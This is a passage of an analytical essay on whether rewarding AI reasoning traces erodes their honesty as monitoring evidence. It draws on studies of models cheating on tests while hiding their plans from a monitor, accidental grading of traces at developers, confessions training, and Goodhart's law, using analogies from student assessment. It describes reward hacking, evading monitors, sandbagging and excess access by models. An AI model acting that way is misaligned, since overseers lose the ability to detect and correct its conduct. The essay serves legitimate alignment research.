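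*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a more worrying result from Mirtaheri and Belkin, who found that a probe applied before any reasoning predicted the use of hints as accurately as a monitor that read the whole trace did. A developer with access to the activations could therefore have predicted hint use just as well without the trace, but overseers outside the company often have only the text.

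Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are better for finding flawed reasoning than for certifying that an answer is sound. The hint experiments support this. If a trace relies on a stolen answer key, the overseer learns something important, even if the trace omits other things. If the trace doesn't mention one, the overseer learns less, and how much less depends on the model.

Suppose that hints influence 30 of every 100 answers, and that traces never mention a hint that had no influence. If a model's traces mention 90% of the influential hints, roughly the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 73 traces won't mention a hint, and 3 of those (4%) will omit one that influenced the answer. If they mention 40%, roughly the rate for Seed-1.6-Flash, 88 traces won't mention a hint, and 18 of those (20%) will omit one that influenced the answer. An overseer can't see this difference by reading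 a single trace, and has to rely on earlier tests of the same model with the same kind of hint.

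## What rewarding the reasoning trace does to its honesty

An overseer who relies on earlier tests of a model has to assume that the model hasn't changed since. But developers keep training their models, and even a reward that depends only on the final answer can change what a trace discloses.

### Four things a developer can score

Suppose a model has to write a program that puts names in alphabetical order. Software will test the program on three lists, all of which the model can see. The model writes a program that just prints the three correct answers. In its trace, it plans to store the answers, reasoning that this will be enough because the checks use only three lists.

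This is cheating, but anyone who reads the trace can catch it. The developer's choice of what to score partly determines whether later versions of the model still write such sentences.

| What the developer scores | Example | Effect on the admission |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome alone | One point if the program passes | It costs nothing, and training reinforces it along with the rest of a successful trace |
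| Correct steps | One point for each sound step | It depends on the scorer, since the remark about three lists is true but the plan is bad |
| How the trace reads | Penalties for length, mixed languages or an unpleasant tone | It costs a little if the trace would be shorter or nicer without it |
| What the trace admits | A penalty if a monitor finds a plan to cheat | It costs a lot |

Scoring only the outcome has the bad effect of rewarding cheating, but it doesn't penalize the model for admitting to it in the reasoning trace. The developer ends up with a model that cheats, but people can see the cheating by reading the trace.

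Penalties for length or tone can make a trace less honest, even though they seem unrelated to honesty. A model penalized for length may drop the sentence about the three lists, because the program works just as well without it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that traces could become less faithful if they are rewarded for being short, using valid steps, keeping to a style or avoiding offensive content. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's traces in one language is another example, though probably one of the milder ones.

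### What the trace score selects for

A developer who scores both the result and the trace can combine them like this:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda R_{\text{trace}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the trace counts. If two attempts have the same outcome, their rewards differ by $\lambda$ times the difference in their trace scores. The second term therefore favours whichever trace scores higher, regardless of what reasoning produced the program. It would favour faithful traces only if the scorer could tell them from unfaithful ones.

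In the sorting example, suppose an honest program passes 20% of the time and a cheating one passes 90%. A monitor reads each trace and gives it −1 if it contains a plan to cheat and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average reward for each kind of attempt. Only one of the last two rows applies, depending on whether the model can cheat without writing out a plan.

| Attempt | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
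|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheating, with the plan in the trace | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Cheating without a written plan, if that is easy (passes 90%) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cheating without a written plan, if that is hard (passes 10%) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the model can easily cheat without writing out a plan, the penalty makes it stop admitting to cheating in its reasoning trace, but it still cheats. If cheating without a written plan is hard, a weight above 0.7 makes honest work the best choice, as the developer wanted. A weight of 0.5 is too low even then, because open cheating still gets more reward than honest work.

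Training can strengthen only what the model happens to try, and a model might also settle into honest work before it ever tries cheating without admitting it. So penalising admissions can stop the cheating, but when the admissions disappear, a developer can't tell from the traces whether the cheating has stopped too.

### Training against a monitor

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They rewarded the model for passing the tests and penalized it when a monitor, a second model that read the trace, found signs that it intended to cheat. They then measured how often the model cheated and how often the monitor detected it.

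Without the penalty, the model often stated its plans in its traces, and a monitor that read them caught more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. After training with the penalty, the monitor flagged fewer cases, partly because the model cheated less. But after enough training, the model still cheated a good deal, and its traces mostly no longer showed it.

The number of alarms was a fair guide to the amount of cheating before training but a poor one afterwards, because alarms had lowered the model's reward whether or not it cheated. A developer who looked only at the monitor would have thought the training had succeeded.

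The experiment used particular tasks and a penalty specifically for admissions, so it doesn't show that every reward on a trace has this effect. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes the common view that any pressure against a trace may obscure its reasoning, but argues that this "need not be inevitable".

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

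Korbak and colleagues' position paper is by about forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, who wrote as individuals. They argue that a trace may reveal misbehaviour because the model may need to write its reasoning down to complete the task, or may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to.

On long problems, a model has to write down intermediate results. Information passes through its layers in only one direction, so a result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only through the text. People can usually follow that text because the model first learned to write from human writing, but they may not always be able to.

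Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, makes a similar argument. The company has little confidence that any leading model's trace gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. It makes the weaker claim that whatever Mythos Preview gains from writing a trace probably doesn't depend on information the trace doesn't legibly include. Replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase didn't hurt its results, so the model doesn't seem to have hidden useful information in the wording of those traces.

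The tendency to write reasoning down is much easier to lose. If a model can store three answers without writing out a plan, a small penalty may be enough to stop it from mentioning the plan. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning internally.

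They also describe ways for a reward to reach the trace indirectly. The same parameters produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers may make its traces more pleasant too. People who rate answers may also see the traces and mark down an answer because they dislike a thought in its trace. Even using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks could affect the traces over several training runs, if the developer keeps repairing only the faults that models mention.

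Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They don't recommend showing traces to all users, because complaints and legal worries could lead developers to train the traces to look safe.

They don't want to ban rewards on traces either. They think a developer might reasonably score a model's steps if doing so greatly improved the model's behaviour and made it only slightly harder to monitor. In the table of rewards, this would be the case where cheating without a plan is hard.

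### Traces can get worse without a direct reward

In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported substantially lower monitorability than in earlier OpenAI models.

In the ordinary tests, where nobody encouraged Astra to avoid detection, a second model acted as a monitor, reading the traces and answering questions about what Astra had done. The monitor did worse with Astra's traces than with those of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most trace lengths.

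Most of the gap came from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed for longer traces, but in two sets of tests Astra's traces remained less informative even at the same length. One set used health questions in which a patient's opinion influenced the model's answers, but the reasons in the traces seemed independent of that opinion.

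Monitors given only the model's actions and final answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor. On the same health questions, they did better because Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often. A model can therefore become more open about an influence in its answers while becoming less open about it in its traces.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's traces, but it was still investigating the cause. During training by reward, Astra became better at controlling what its traces contained when instructed to, and also better at solving problems without writing any reasoning. A model that needs its trace less has more freedom over what goes into it. OpenAI cites tests by the AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks Astra can manage without a trace may have become about ten times longer.

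OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what affects two proxies for monitorability, which are how well models perform without a trace and how well they can control their traces. Models that are better at predicting text before any training with rewards can do more without a trace, and some architecture changes also help. Training with rewards and training on text written by other models can both increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

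The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

These results support the word "fragile" in the position paper's subtitle. They also suggest that a simple rule against rewarding traces is not enough, since Astra's developers seem to have largely followed that rule and its traces still became less informative. The results don't show that direct rewards are harmless, because a direct penalty could have made the traces even worse.

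### Who leaves traces out of the reward

OpenAI's policy is not to grade traces directly when it trains reasoning models. It compares the trace to a private space when explaining why traces should be monitorable: a model can think there without punishment, much as people aren't punished for their private thoughts. This is close to the reasoning behind the unmarked diary in New South Wales, except that OpenAI does read the traces. If traces aren't rewarded for pleasing anyone, training should favour whatever reasoning is most useful for getting the answer.

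Anthropic clarified in December 2025 that it had still not trained on the trace when developing Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it explained that its main reason is to keep its tests meaningful. A model trained on a safety test may learn to do well on that test alone, and rewarding traces could affect such tests even when the training tasks look different from them.

But the April document disclosed two exceptions for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had trained it to imitate transcripts from older models, and had selected some of them using filters that could read the traces. A technical error had also given the reward software access to the traces in about 8% of training episodes, mostly for office work, operating a computer through its screen, and some science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

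Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test, models had to complete a second task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long traces, the success rate rose from roughly 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error might have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable, and nobody has trained a copy without the error for comparison.

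Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the accidents revealed a careless process, and listed two earlier cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic had exposed Opus 4's traces to oversight during training, apparently because it hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. A separate error then exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training.

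Redwood suggested that someone at Anthropic could have read 100 random examples of what the reward software received. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance of finding at least one among them would have been

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

For an error affecting 0.01% of samples, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood also proposed an automatic check in which software changes only the trace and tests whether the reward changes.

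The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own traces out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to look for such errors and found that it had made them too. During some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grading models could see the traces. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

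Two leading developers say they try not to reward traces, but both have done so by accident, and neither found a definite effect. Not every developer has such a policy, since DeepSeek rewarded R1's traces for language and included them when it scored responses for safety.

### What a small accident could hide

OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings before publication. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

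OpenAI mainly argued that letting the graders see the traces had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed about the same during the affected training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, another of the affected models, and the retrained model's score was no different. It didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but Redwood's reviewer was more worried about a narrow one. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the traces that graders could see, and the graders marked down only those traces. Over time, the model could learn not to mention the wish. Its monitorability score wouldn't change, because the standard tests cover other things.

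Graders could see traces in 1.5% of that model's episodes, so the penalty would apply in

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

of all episodes, or 15 in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip.) That sounds negligible, but companies train these models on so many episodes that even a tiny fraction may amount to more training than most published experiments use. The reviewer couldn't settle the question because the amount is a commercial secret.

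OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces, and all but one affected more samples than the accident had. It found no change in the properties it measured, such as how confident the traces sounded. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but pointed out that a rare remark might disappear faster than a general habit of style.

The reviewer guessed there was a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed mentions of worrying goals. Even if it had, the traces would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The main loss would be early evidence of a problem with the model, and that problem could also pass to later models trained on its output.

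Redwood thinks other kinds of pressure may matter more than these accidents. Rewards for good answers can also affect traces, and models trained to imitate older models' traces can inherit their omissions. According to Anthropic, some early models in Mythos Preview's line had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, mostly because of such indirect pressures. His guess, made before Astra came out, suggests that removing every accidental grader would still leave much of the problem.

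### Rewards for text that people can check

A developer can reward a model's writing without punishing admissions, for example by rewarding solutions that a weaker model or a busy person can follow and check. A sorting program that only stores the sorted versions of three lists should score badly, because a careful reader can see that it won't work for a fourth.

Rewarding legible solutions differs from penalising bad thoughts because it applies to the solution the user receives, so the developer can leave the trace out of the score. But the model may still have guessed the answer and then written a tidy derivation of it. Rewarding clear answers may also affect how the model writes its trace, which could become clearer by omitting awkward details.

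Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, take a more direct approach and reward the trace for being informative about the output. Their measure is called mutual information. Let $X$ be the question, $Z$ the trace and $O$ the output. Then

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z)$$

where $H$ measures how uncertain a reader is about the output. If a model cheats half the time, a reader who sees only the question has one bit of uncertainty about whether it cheated. A trace that always discloses cheating removes the whole bit. A trace that reads the same either way removes none of it.

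In the sorting example, this reward would favour a cheat whose trace contains the plan over one whose trace doesn't. It doesn't make cheating less attractive, so the developer has to deal with that separately. In their summary of *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar stress that the reward needs no labels and no monitor, so the model isn't trained to produce traces that a monitor would rate highly.

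They tested the method on three models whose traces had become less monitorable through training. One had been trained to write shorter traces, one against a monitor and one on artificial documents. The method restored most or all of the lost monitorability. In models with undamaged traces, it helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour and made the final answer depend more on the reasoning. This is fairly strong evidence that rewarding a trace can improve it. A test on a model as large as Astra would strengthen that evidence.

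One weakness is that an overseer usually cares about a particular fact $Y$, such as whether the model cheated, and the reward covers everything about the output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* splits the total into two parts:

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = I_{\text{cheating}} + I_{\text{rest}}$$

The information a trace gives about the output can be divided into information about cheating and everything else. Training could increase the total by adding detail about the program's layout while removing information about cheating. The article avoids this problem by assuming that training adds relevant information without removing any. That seems optimistic if the trace also has to be short.

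A trace can also help predict an output without explaining it. If the model copied its whole program into the trace before submitting it, a reader could predict the output perfectly but would learn nothing about why the model chose that program.

### Training a model to admit what went wrong

After early users inside the company saw Mythos Preview take more access than it should have or do destructive things to get round obstacles, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. Some began with a transcript in which the behaviour had already happened, and rewarded the model for admitting what had gone wrong and not making it worse.

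The model had already broken the rules, so the way to score well was to admit it. Anthropic also gave no reward for finishing the original task. In the combined formula, this removes the outcome term that made an unannounced cheat worth 0.9, so the model had nothing to gain by breaking the rules more discreetly.

Anthropic didn't report how much the admission tasks achieved by themselves. It built the new tasks to differ from its safety tests and from the internal work where the trouble first appeared, so any improvement on those tests or in that work would have to come from the model applying what it learned more widely. A model might also become very good at admitting to misconduct in a prepared transcript and still omit a shortcut that it took itself.

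### A separate report that earns a reward for honesty

OpenAI's "confessions" method leaves the reasoning trace unscored and adds a second text, which the model writes after its answer. This text lists what a good answer should have done, whether the model's answer did so, and any doubts or conflicts along the way. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a judge scores this text only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can earn a further reward by admitting it.

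Let $v$ be the chance that the judge accepts a true confession and $d$ the chance that it accepts a false denial. After cheating, the model can expect

$$R_{\text{task}} + v \quad \text{if it confesses}, \qquad R_{\text{task}} + d \quad \text{if it denies it}$$

The task reward is the same whether the model confesses or denies, so honesty earns more reward whenever $v$ is greater than $d$. If false denials fool the judge half the time, true confessions must convince it more than half the time. Barak and colleagues think $v$ will usually be greater, because a model that stored three answers can point to the line where it did so, and the judge can easily check. By contrast, a penalty for bad thoughts lowers the model's reward for admitting what it did.

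But the developer has to keep the confession's reward from affecting the original answer. Otherwise, training could favour whichever misconduct is easiest to confess convincingly.

In one experiment, Barak and colleagues used the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In a letter from a chef, for example, the sentences were supposed to alternate between 12 and 18 words, but the model put "(12)" after an opening sentence of only 11. During training, the judge got worse at spotting answers that broke the rules because the model learned to fool it. The confessions still became more accurate, eventually approaching 100%. In its confession for the chef's letter, the model admitted that the counts were wrong.

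The result is encouraging because a poor judge was enough. But sentence lengths are unusually easy to check once someone points out the problem. A subtle bias in a medical recommendation would be harder for the model to detect and for the judge to confirm.

In other tests, training made models that had misbehaved more likely to link their behaviour to a specific failure. It made little difference for models that hadn't misbehaved, since most of their confessions were already accurate. Results got worse on one test, in which a model had a reason to do badly on purpose. In most of these confessions, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't give its motive. Barak and colleagues treat them as borderline, but an overseer would most want to know the motive.

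Confessions were also less reliable when the model had failed because it was confused, since a model can't report a mistake it hasn't recognised. And confessions cover only a fixed set of questions, while a trace might include something nobody thought to ask about.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions and reasoning traces as evidence by giving a monitor one, the other or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the trace, though confessions sometimes helped. Many of the tests were about whether a hint had influenced an answer, which isn't wrongdoing and so isn't quite what confessions are for. The researchers regard the comparison as a first attempt.

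Confessions work even when a model writes no trace, so they could still be useful if models like Astra keep writing less. The judge doesn't need to know the right answer, so developers can use confessions throughout ordinary training instead of only in special safety exercises. But a confession comes after the act, so an overseer who wants to stop a model before it deletes a database still needs to monitor its trace or its actions.

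## Does the lesson from students hold for models?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The research on students suggests that rewarding traces would put this evidence at risk. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Marking a record improves the record.
2. A record can improve while the process behind it stays the same.
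3. The assessor can't reliably tell when this has happened.
4. Training by reward acts on models in the relevant way, so that whatever the reward favours becomes more common.
5. Therefore, rewarding a trace weakens it as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

Some of these premises have much better support than others. The conclusion also needs an assumption that isn't on the list. Some invented numbers make that assumption easier to see.

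### How a good record loses its value

Suppose that 50 of 100 students follow a real process, trying out several ideas before they choose one, and the other 50 build the first thing they think of. Before the school marks process records, 80% of the first group produce a good record. So do 20% of the others, perhaps because they write well. The chance that a good record reflects a real process is

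$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%$$

Once the school starts marking records, the rates rise to 90% and 70%, and the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 56\%$$

| | Before marking | After marking |
|---|---|---|
| Good records from students with a real process | 40 | 45 |
| Good records from other students | 10 | 35 |
| Poor records from students with a real process | 10 | 5 |
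| Poor records from other students | 40 | 15 |
| Chance that a good record reflects a real process | 80% | 56% |
| Chance that a poor record reflects no real process | 80% | 75% |

No student has changed how they design, but the school now receives 80 good records instead of 50, so it may well think that marking has worked. Without seeing a record, a teacher would put the chance that a student followed a real process at 50%. A good record used to raise that by 30 percentage points, and now raises it by only 6.

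A poor record is still a fairly reliable warning, but it has become rare. Only 15 of the 50 students who skipped the process now have one, compared with 40 before. When OpenAI trained a model against a monitor, the monitor's alarms became rarer in much the same way.

The missing assumption is that marking raises the rate of good records by a larger factor among students without a real process than among students with one. Before marking, students with a real process were four times as likely as the others to produce a good record, and afterwards only 1.3 times as likely. If marking had instead raised the rates to 96% and 22%, the ratio would have risen to 4.4, and a good record would have become better evidence of a real process. That is possible but unlikely, because students with a real process had little room to improve. Even if all of them produced good records, the ratio would fall below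 four if more than 25% of the other students did too.

Marking might also persuade more students to follow a real process. If the number who did rose from 50 to 76 out of 100, a student with a good record would again have about an 80% chance of having followed one. The school should be pleased, because the work would be better. But the record would still be worse evidence, because a teacher could be 76% confident before she opened it, and reading it would add only about 4 percentage points.

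### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people rely on it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern wrote this in 1997 about examination performance, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry from an open-research training project. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1976 that when teachers aim at test scores, the scores lose their value as indicators and the teaching gets worse, though in the invented school only the first happens.

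David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways a measure can fail into four types. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional type with a basketball team chosen on height alone. Height is only loosely related to skill, so the tallest players won't be the best. In the extremal type, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down beyond it. Ten pages of notes may show more thought than two, but four hundred pages probably don't.

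The causal type of Goodhart's law fits premise 2. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that a measure and a goal may be correlated without one causing the other, so changing the measure may not advance the goal. Good designers may tend to have full sketchbooks, but filling a sketchbook won't necessarily make anyone a good designer. The adversarial type involves someone gaming the measure on purpose, but the causal type doesn't. Goodhart's law can therefore apply to a model's traces even if the model can't scheme, though people who doubt that a model could scheme sometimes conclude otherwise.

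Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show mathematically that a measure can stop being informative while the goal goes on improving. They write the measure as the goal plus an error:

$$M = G + \xi$$

They then look only at cases where $M$ is very high. If $G$ and $\xi$ both follow bell curves and $G$ varies more, the average of $G$ keeps rising with $M$, but the correlation between $G$ and $M$ falls towards zero. They call this benign. At a school in this position, the top-scoring students would be excellent designers, but the small differences between their scores would hardly help to rank them.

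The result is much worse if the error is occasionally enormous and the goal's value isn't, because the highest scores then come mainly from error. In one example, large errors also tend to occur when the goal's value is low, so pushing the measure up moves the goal's average value towards its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi represent optimisation as selecting higher and higher scores from a fixed population, as a university does when it makes a shortlist. Marks and training also change the population, because they lead students and models to develop new behaviour. A developer therefore can't use their mathematics to determine whether rewarding traces will be benign.

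### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how rewarding measured results affects the work, whereas Goodhart's law is about the effect on the measure. In their model, an employer can't observe effort directly and pays according to measured results, while a worker divides effort among several tasks. If the employer can measure only some of the tasks, paying for those draws effort away from the rest.

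Holmstrom and Milgrom took their main example from an argument about paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Their paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

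The model doesn't imply that measured work should always go unrewarded. Suppose a school can measure the effort that a potter puts into her process record but not the effort she puts into designing. Let $b_R$ be the value to the school of an extra hour on the record, $b_D$ the value of an extra hour of designing, and $s$ the number of hours of designing that she gives up for each extra hour on the record. Leaving out measurement error, the best reward for an hour on the record is

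$$\alpha = b_R - s\,b_D$$

If an hour of designing is worth three times as much as an hour on the record, the formula gives these results:

| Effect of an extra hour on the record | $s$ | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| She designs for 10 minutes more | −1/6 | 1.5 |
| No effect on designing | 0 | 1 |
| She designs for 10 minutes less | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| She designs for 20 minutes less | 1/3 | 0 |
| She designs for 30 minutes less | 1/2 | −0.5 |

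Much of the disagreement about design folders is about the value of $s$. It was probably negative for the boy who could improve an idea only once it was on paper, and marks for sketching helped him. It was positive for the girl who turned her tally chart into a spider diagram to save a few marks. A school that uses the same mark scheme for everyone has to guess the average $s$ across its students.

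Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract can be a fixed wage, with no reward for the part the employer can measure. This holds only because they assume people do some work willingly. A student who likes making things will design without marks for it, but one who doesn't might do nothing.

Using two measures can sometimes solve the problem. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) considers a student who can study, cheat in the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both scores, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If each score counts for half, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or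 copying adds 1.5.

Combining the two scores works because honest effort improves both, while each trick improves only one. That is a good reason to mark a portfolio together with a conversation about it. But the method fails if one trick improves both scores. For example, a chatbot might write the student's reflection and then rehearse the student for the interview. The method also fails if the tricks earn points too quickly. If an hour of study adds 1 point to each score, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them, no weighting of the two scores makes study worthwhile.

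Repeated assessment can solve even that case. In *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021), knowledge carries over from one round to the next, so an hour of study keeps earning points, while an hour of cheating helps only once. A teacher can then make study worthwhile by weighting the two scores equally in every round. In a simple version of the example, cheating would still earn more points than study in the last week of the course, when students are also most likely to fake their sketchbooks.

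### Which premises rest on evidence

Premise 1 is fairly well supported. Pupils have told researchers that they add sketches to get marks, and DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language made its model's reasoning traces easier to read. But a reward has to be strong enough to change behavior, and OpenAI's accidental grading of traces had no clear effect.

For premise 2, the evidence about models is better than the evidence about students. Researchers could only infer that the boy in the badge class had chosen his design early, whereas OpenAI's researchers could count their model's cheating separately from its admissions, and they found that the two counts diverged.

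However, they had penalised the model for its admissions. Most process rewards are for valid steps, and there is much less evidence that these lead models to write tidy traces for guessed answers. The three solutions to the cracked-bowls problem show that this could happen, but they are invented. Uesato and colleagues improved the written steps by scoring them, but didn't test whether the better steps had produced the answers. Applying premise 2 to ordinary process rewards therefore relies largely on analogy.

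Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) give some support for Premise 3 in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They deleted one sentence at a time from the traces of two models and had each model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with degrees then read the traces and tried to pick the influential sentence out of four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

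One of the problems was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model did not go on to write that each sprint is 60 metres. Missing that influence is understandable, and the example suggests that the test was stricter than premise 3 requires. Removing a filler phrase can change the next sentence without changing how the model solves the problem, so a reader could fail this test and still spot a plan to cheat. The problems were also so easy that the models got all of them right.

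The better evidence for premise 3 comes from accounts that had already been improved. Raters couldn't tell explanations of real choices from explanations of swapped ones, and OpenAI's monitor missed most of the cheating that remained after training. The premise claims only that assessors can't rely on their judgement, so it doesn't matter that neither result shows they are always fooled.

### Does a reward act on a model as a mark acts on a student?

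Premise 4 carries the argument from students to models. The mechanism is easy to see in a common form of training, which Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, also use. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same question, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Training makes an attempt's text more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem reach the right answer, and a scorer gives four of the traces an extra point. Those four get $A_i = +0.5$ and the other four get $A_i = -0.5$, so the difference depends entirely on what the scorer rewards. If it gives the point for a confident tone, the model becomes more likely to write confidently, regardless of how it reached its answers.

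Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. They treat a model as dividing limited effort among several qualities, of which the developer scores only some. If the developer values a quality at $w$ and rewards it at $r$, the model behaves as if its weight were

$$\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w \quad \text{if scored}, \qquad (1-\lambda)w \quad \text{if not}$$

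Here $\lambda$ is the degree to which the reward, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. Suppose a developer gives convincing and faithful traces a weight of 1 each, but can reward only the convincing ones, also with a weight of 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, the weights driving the model's behaviour are 1 for convincing traces and 0.4 for faithful ones.

Because Wang and Huang say "as if", their argument doesn't require a model to want marks. It requires only that the model's behaviour fit this pattern, which researchers can test. But their claim that the distortion is inevitable depends on an assumption in their main proof that effort on one quality never helps another. Under that assumption, effort spent on the record always takes effort away from something else, so the proof excludes cases like the sketch that improves the bowl.

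### Motives, memory and repetition

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that workers and students bring their own goals, whereas designers set the goals of an AI. A student may dislike lying, respect her teacher or fear being caught, and any of these can hold her back when the mark scheme rewards making things up. A model may also have learned a tendency towards honesty, but training adjusts the parameters behind that tendency, so a reward that conflicts with honesty can erode it. This makes the argument stronger for models than for students.

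A student who annotates her sketchbook in the last week of a project has forgotten much of what she did, whereas a model can still read its earlier text while it works, which removes forgetting as a source of error. But having that text doesn't give the model access to its own calculations, as Claude showed when it gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59.

Repetition is another reason to think the lesson holds for models. A student gets marks for a few portfolios in her school career. In the shortest of Yan and Hewitt's training runs, a model made 15,360 scored attempts, over 120 rounds of 16 questions with eight attempts at each question. Companies use far more. A trick that a student would never stumble on has many chances to turn up, and training reinforces it each time it scores well.

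Process rewards can improve a model's reasoning directly because they change the parameters that produce both the trace and the answer. This is the best reason to think they could help. A mark on a sketchbook changes a student's thinking only if she decides to work differently, so developers have more reason than teachers to hope for better thinking, though they would need to check that it had improved.

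Students can rewrite a page when told to, but reasoning models have been surprisingly bad at reshaping their traces on instruction. OpenAI found that larger models were somewhat better at it, but that further training and longer reasoning made models worse. These results are only partly reassuring, because GPT-6 Astra later improved at this and because a reward doesn't work by giving instructions.

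### When the record is part of the work

A potter who has to fit a lid to a jar may draw both to scale to find the right diameter. The drawing only helps if she does it properly. A model that needs its trace to solve a long problem is in a similar position. Premise 2 is much weaker in that case, because the record is largely the same as the process.

The economist Michael Spence showed that an employer can use a qualification to identify able workers only if it is sufficiently harder for less able workers to get. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* suggests applying this idea to AI systems that ask for human help. It also applies to process records, which are good evidence as long as inventing one takes more effort than doing the work. Chatbots have made it very easy to invent a written reflection.

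A model that writes plausible steps without doing the reasoning will usually get a hard problem wrong and lose the outcome reward. It still earns that reward on an easy problem, because it can answer correctly without a reasoning trace. Rewarding how a trace looks should therefore do the most damage on easy problems.

Even a necessary trace can leave out something important. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which the model needed its trace to reach the answer, but a monitor reading the trace failed to detect what had influenced the answer. Similarly, the potter might need her scale drawing to make the lid, but the drawing might not show that she copied the shape from a friend.

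### Running the work again

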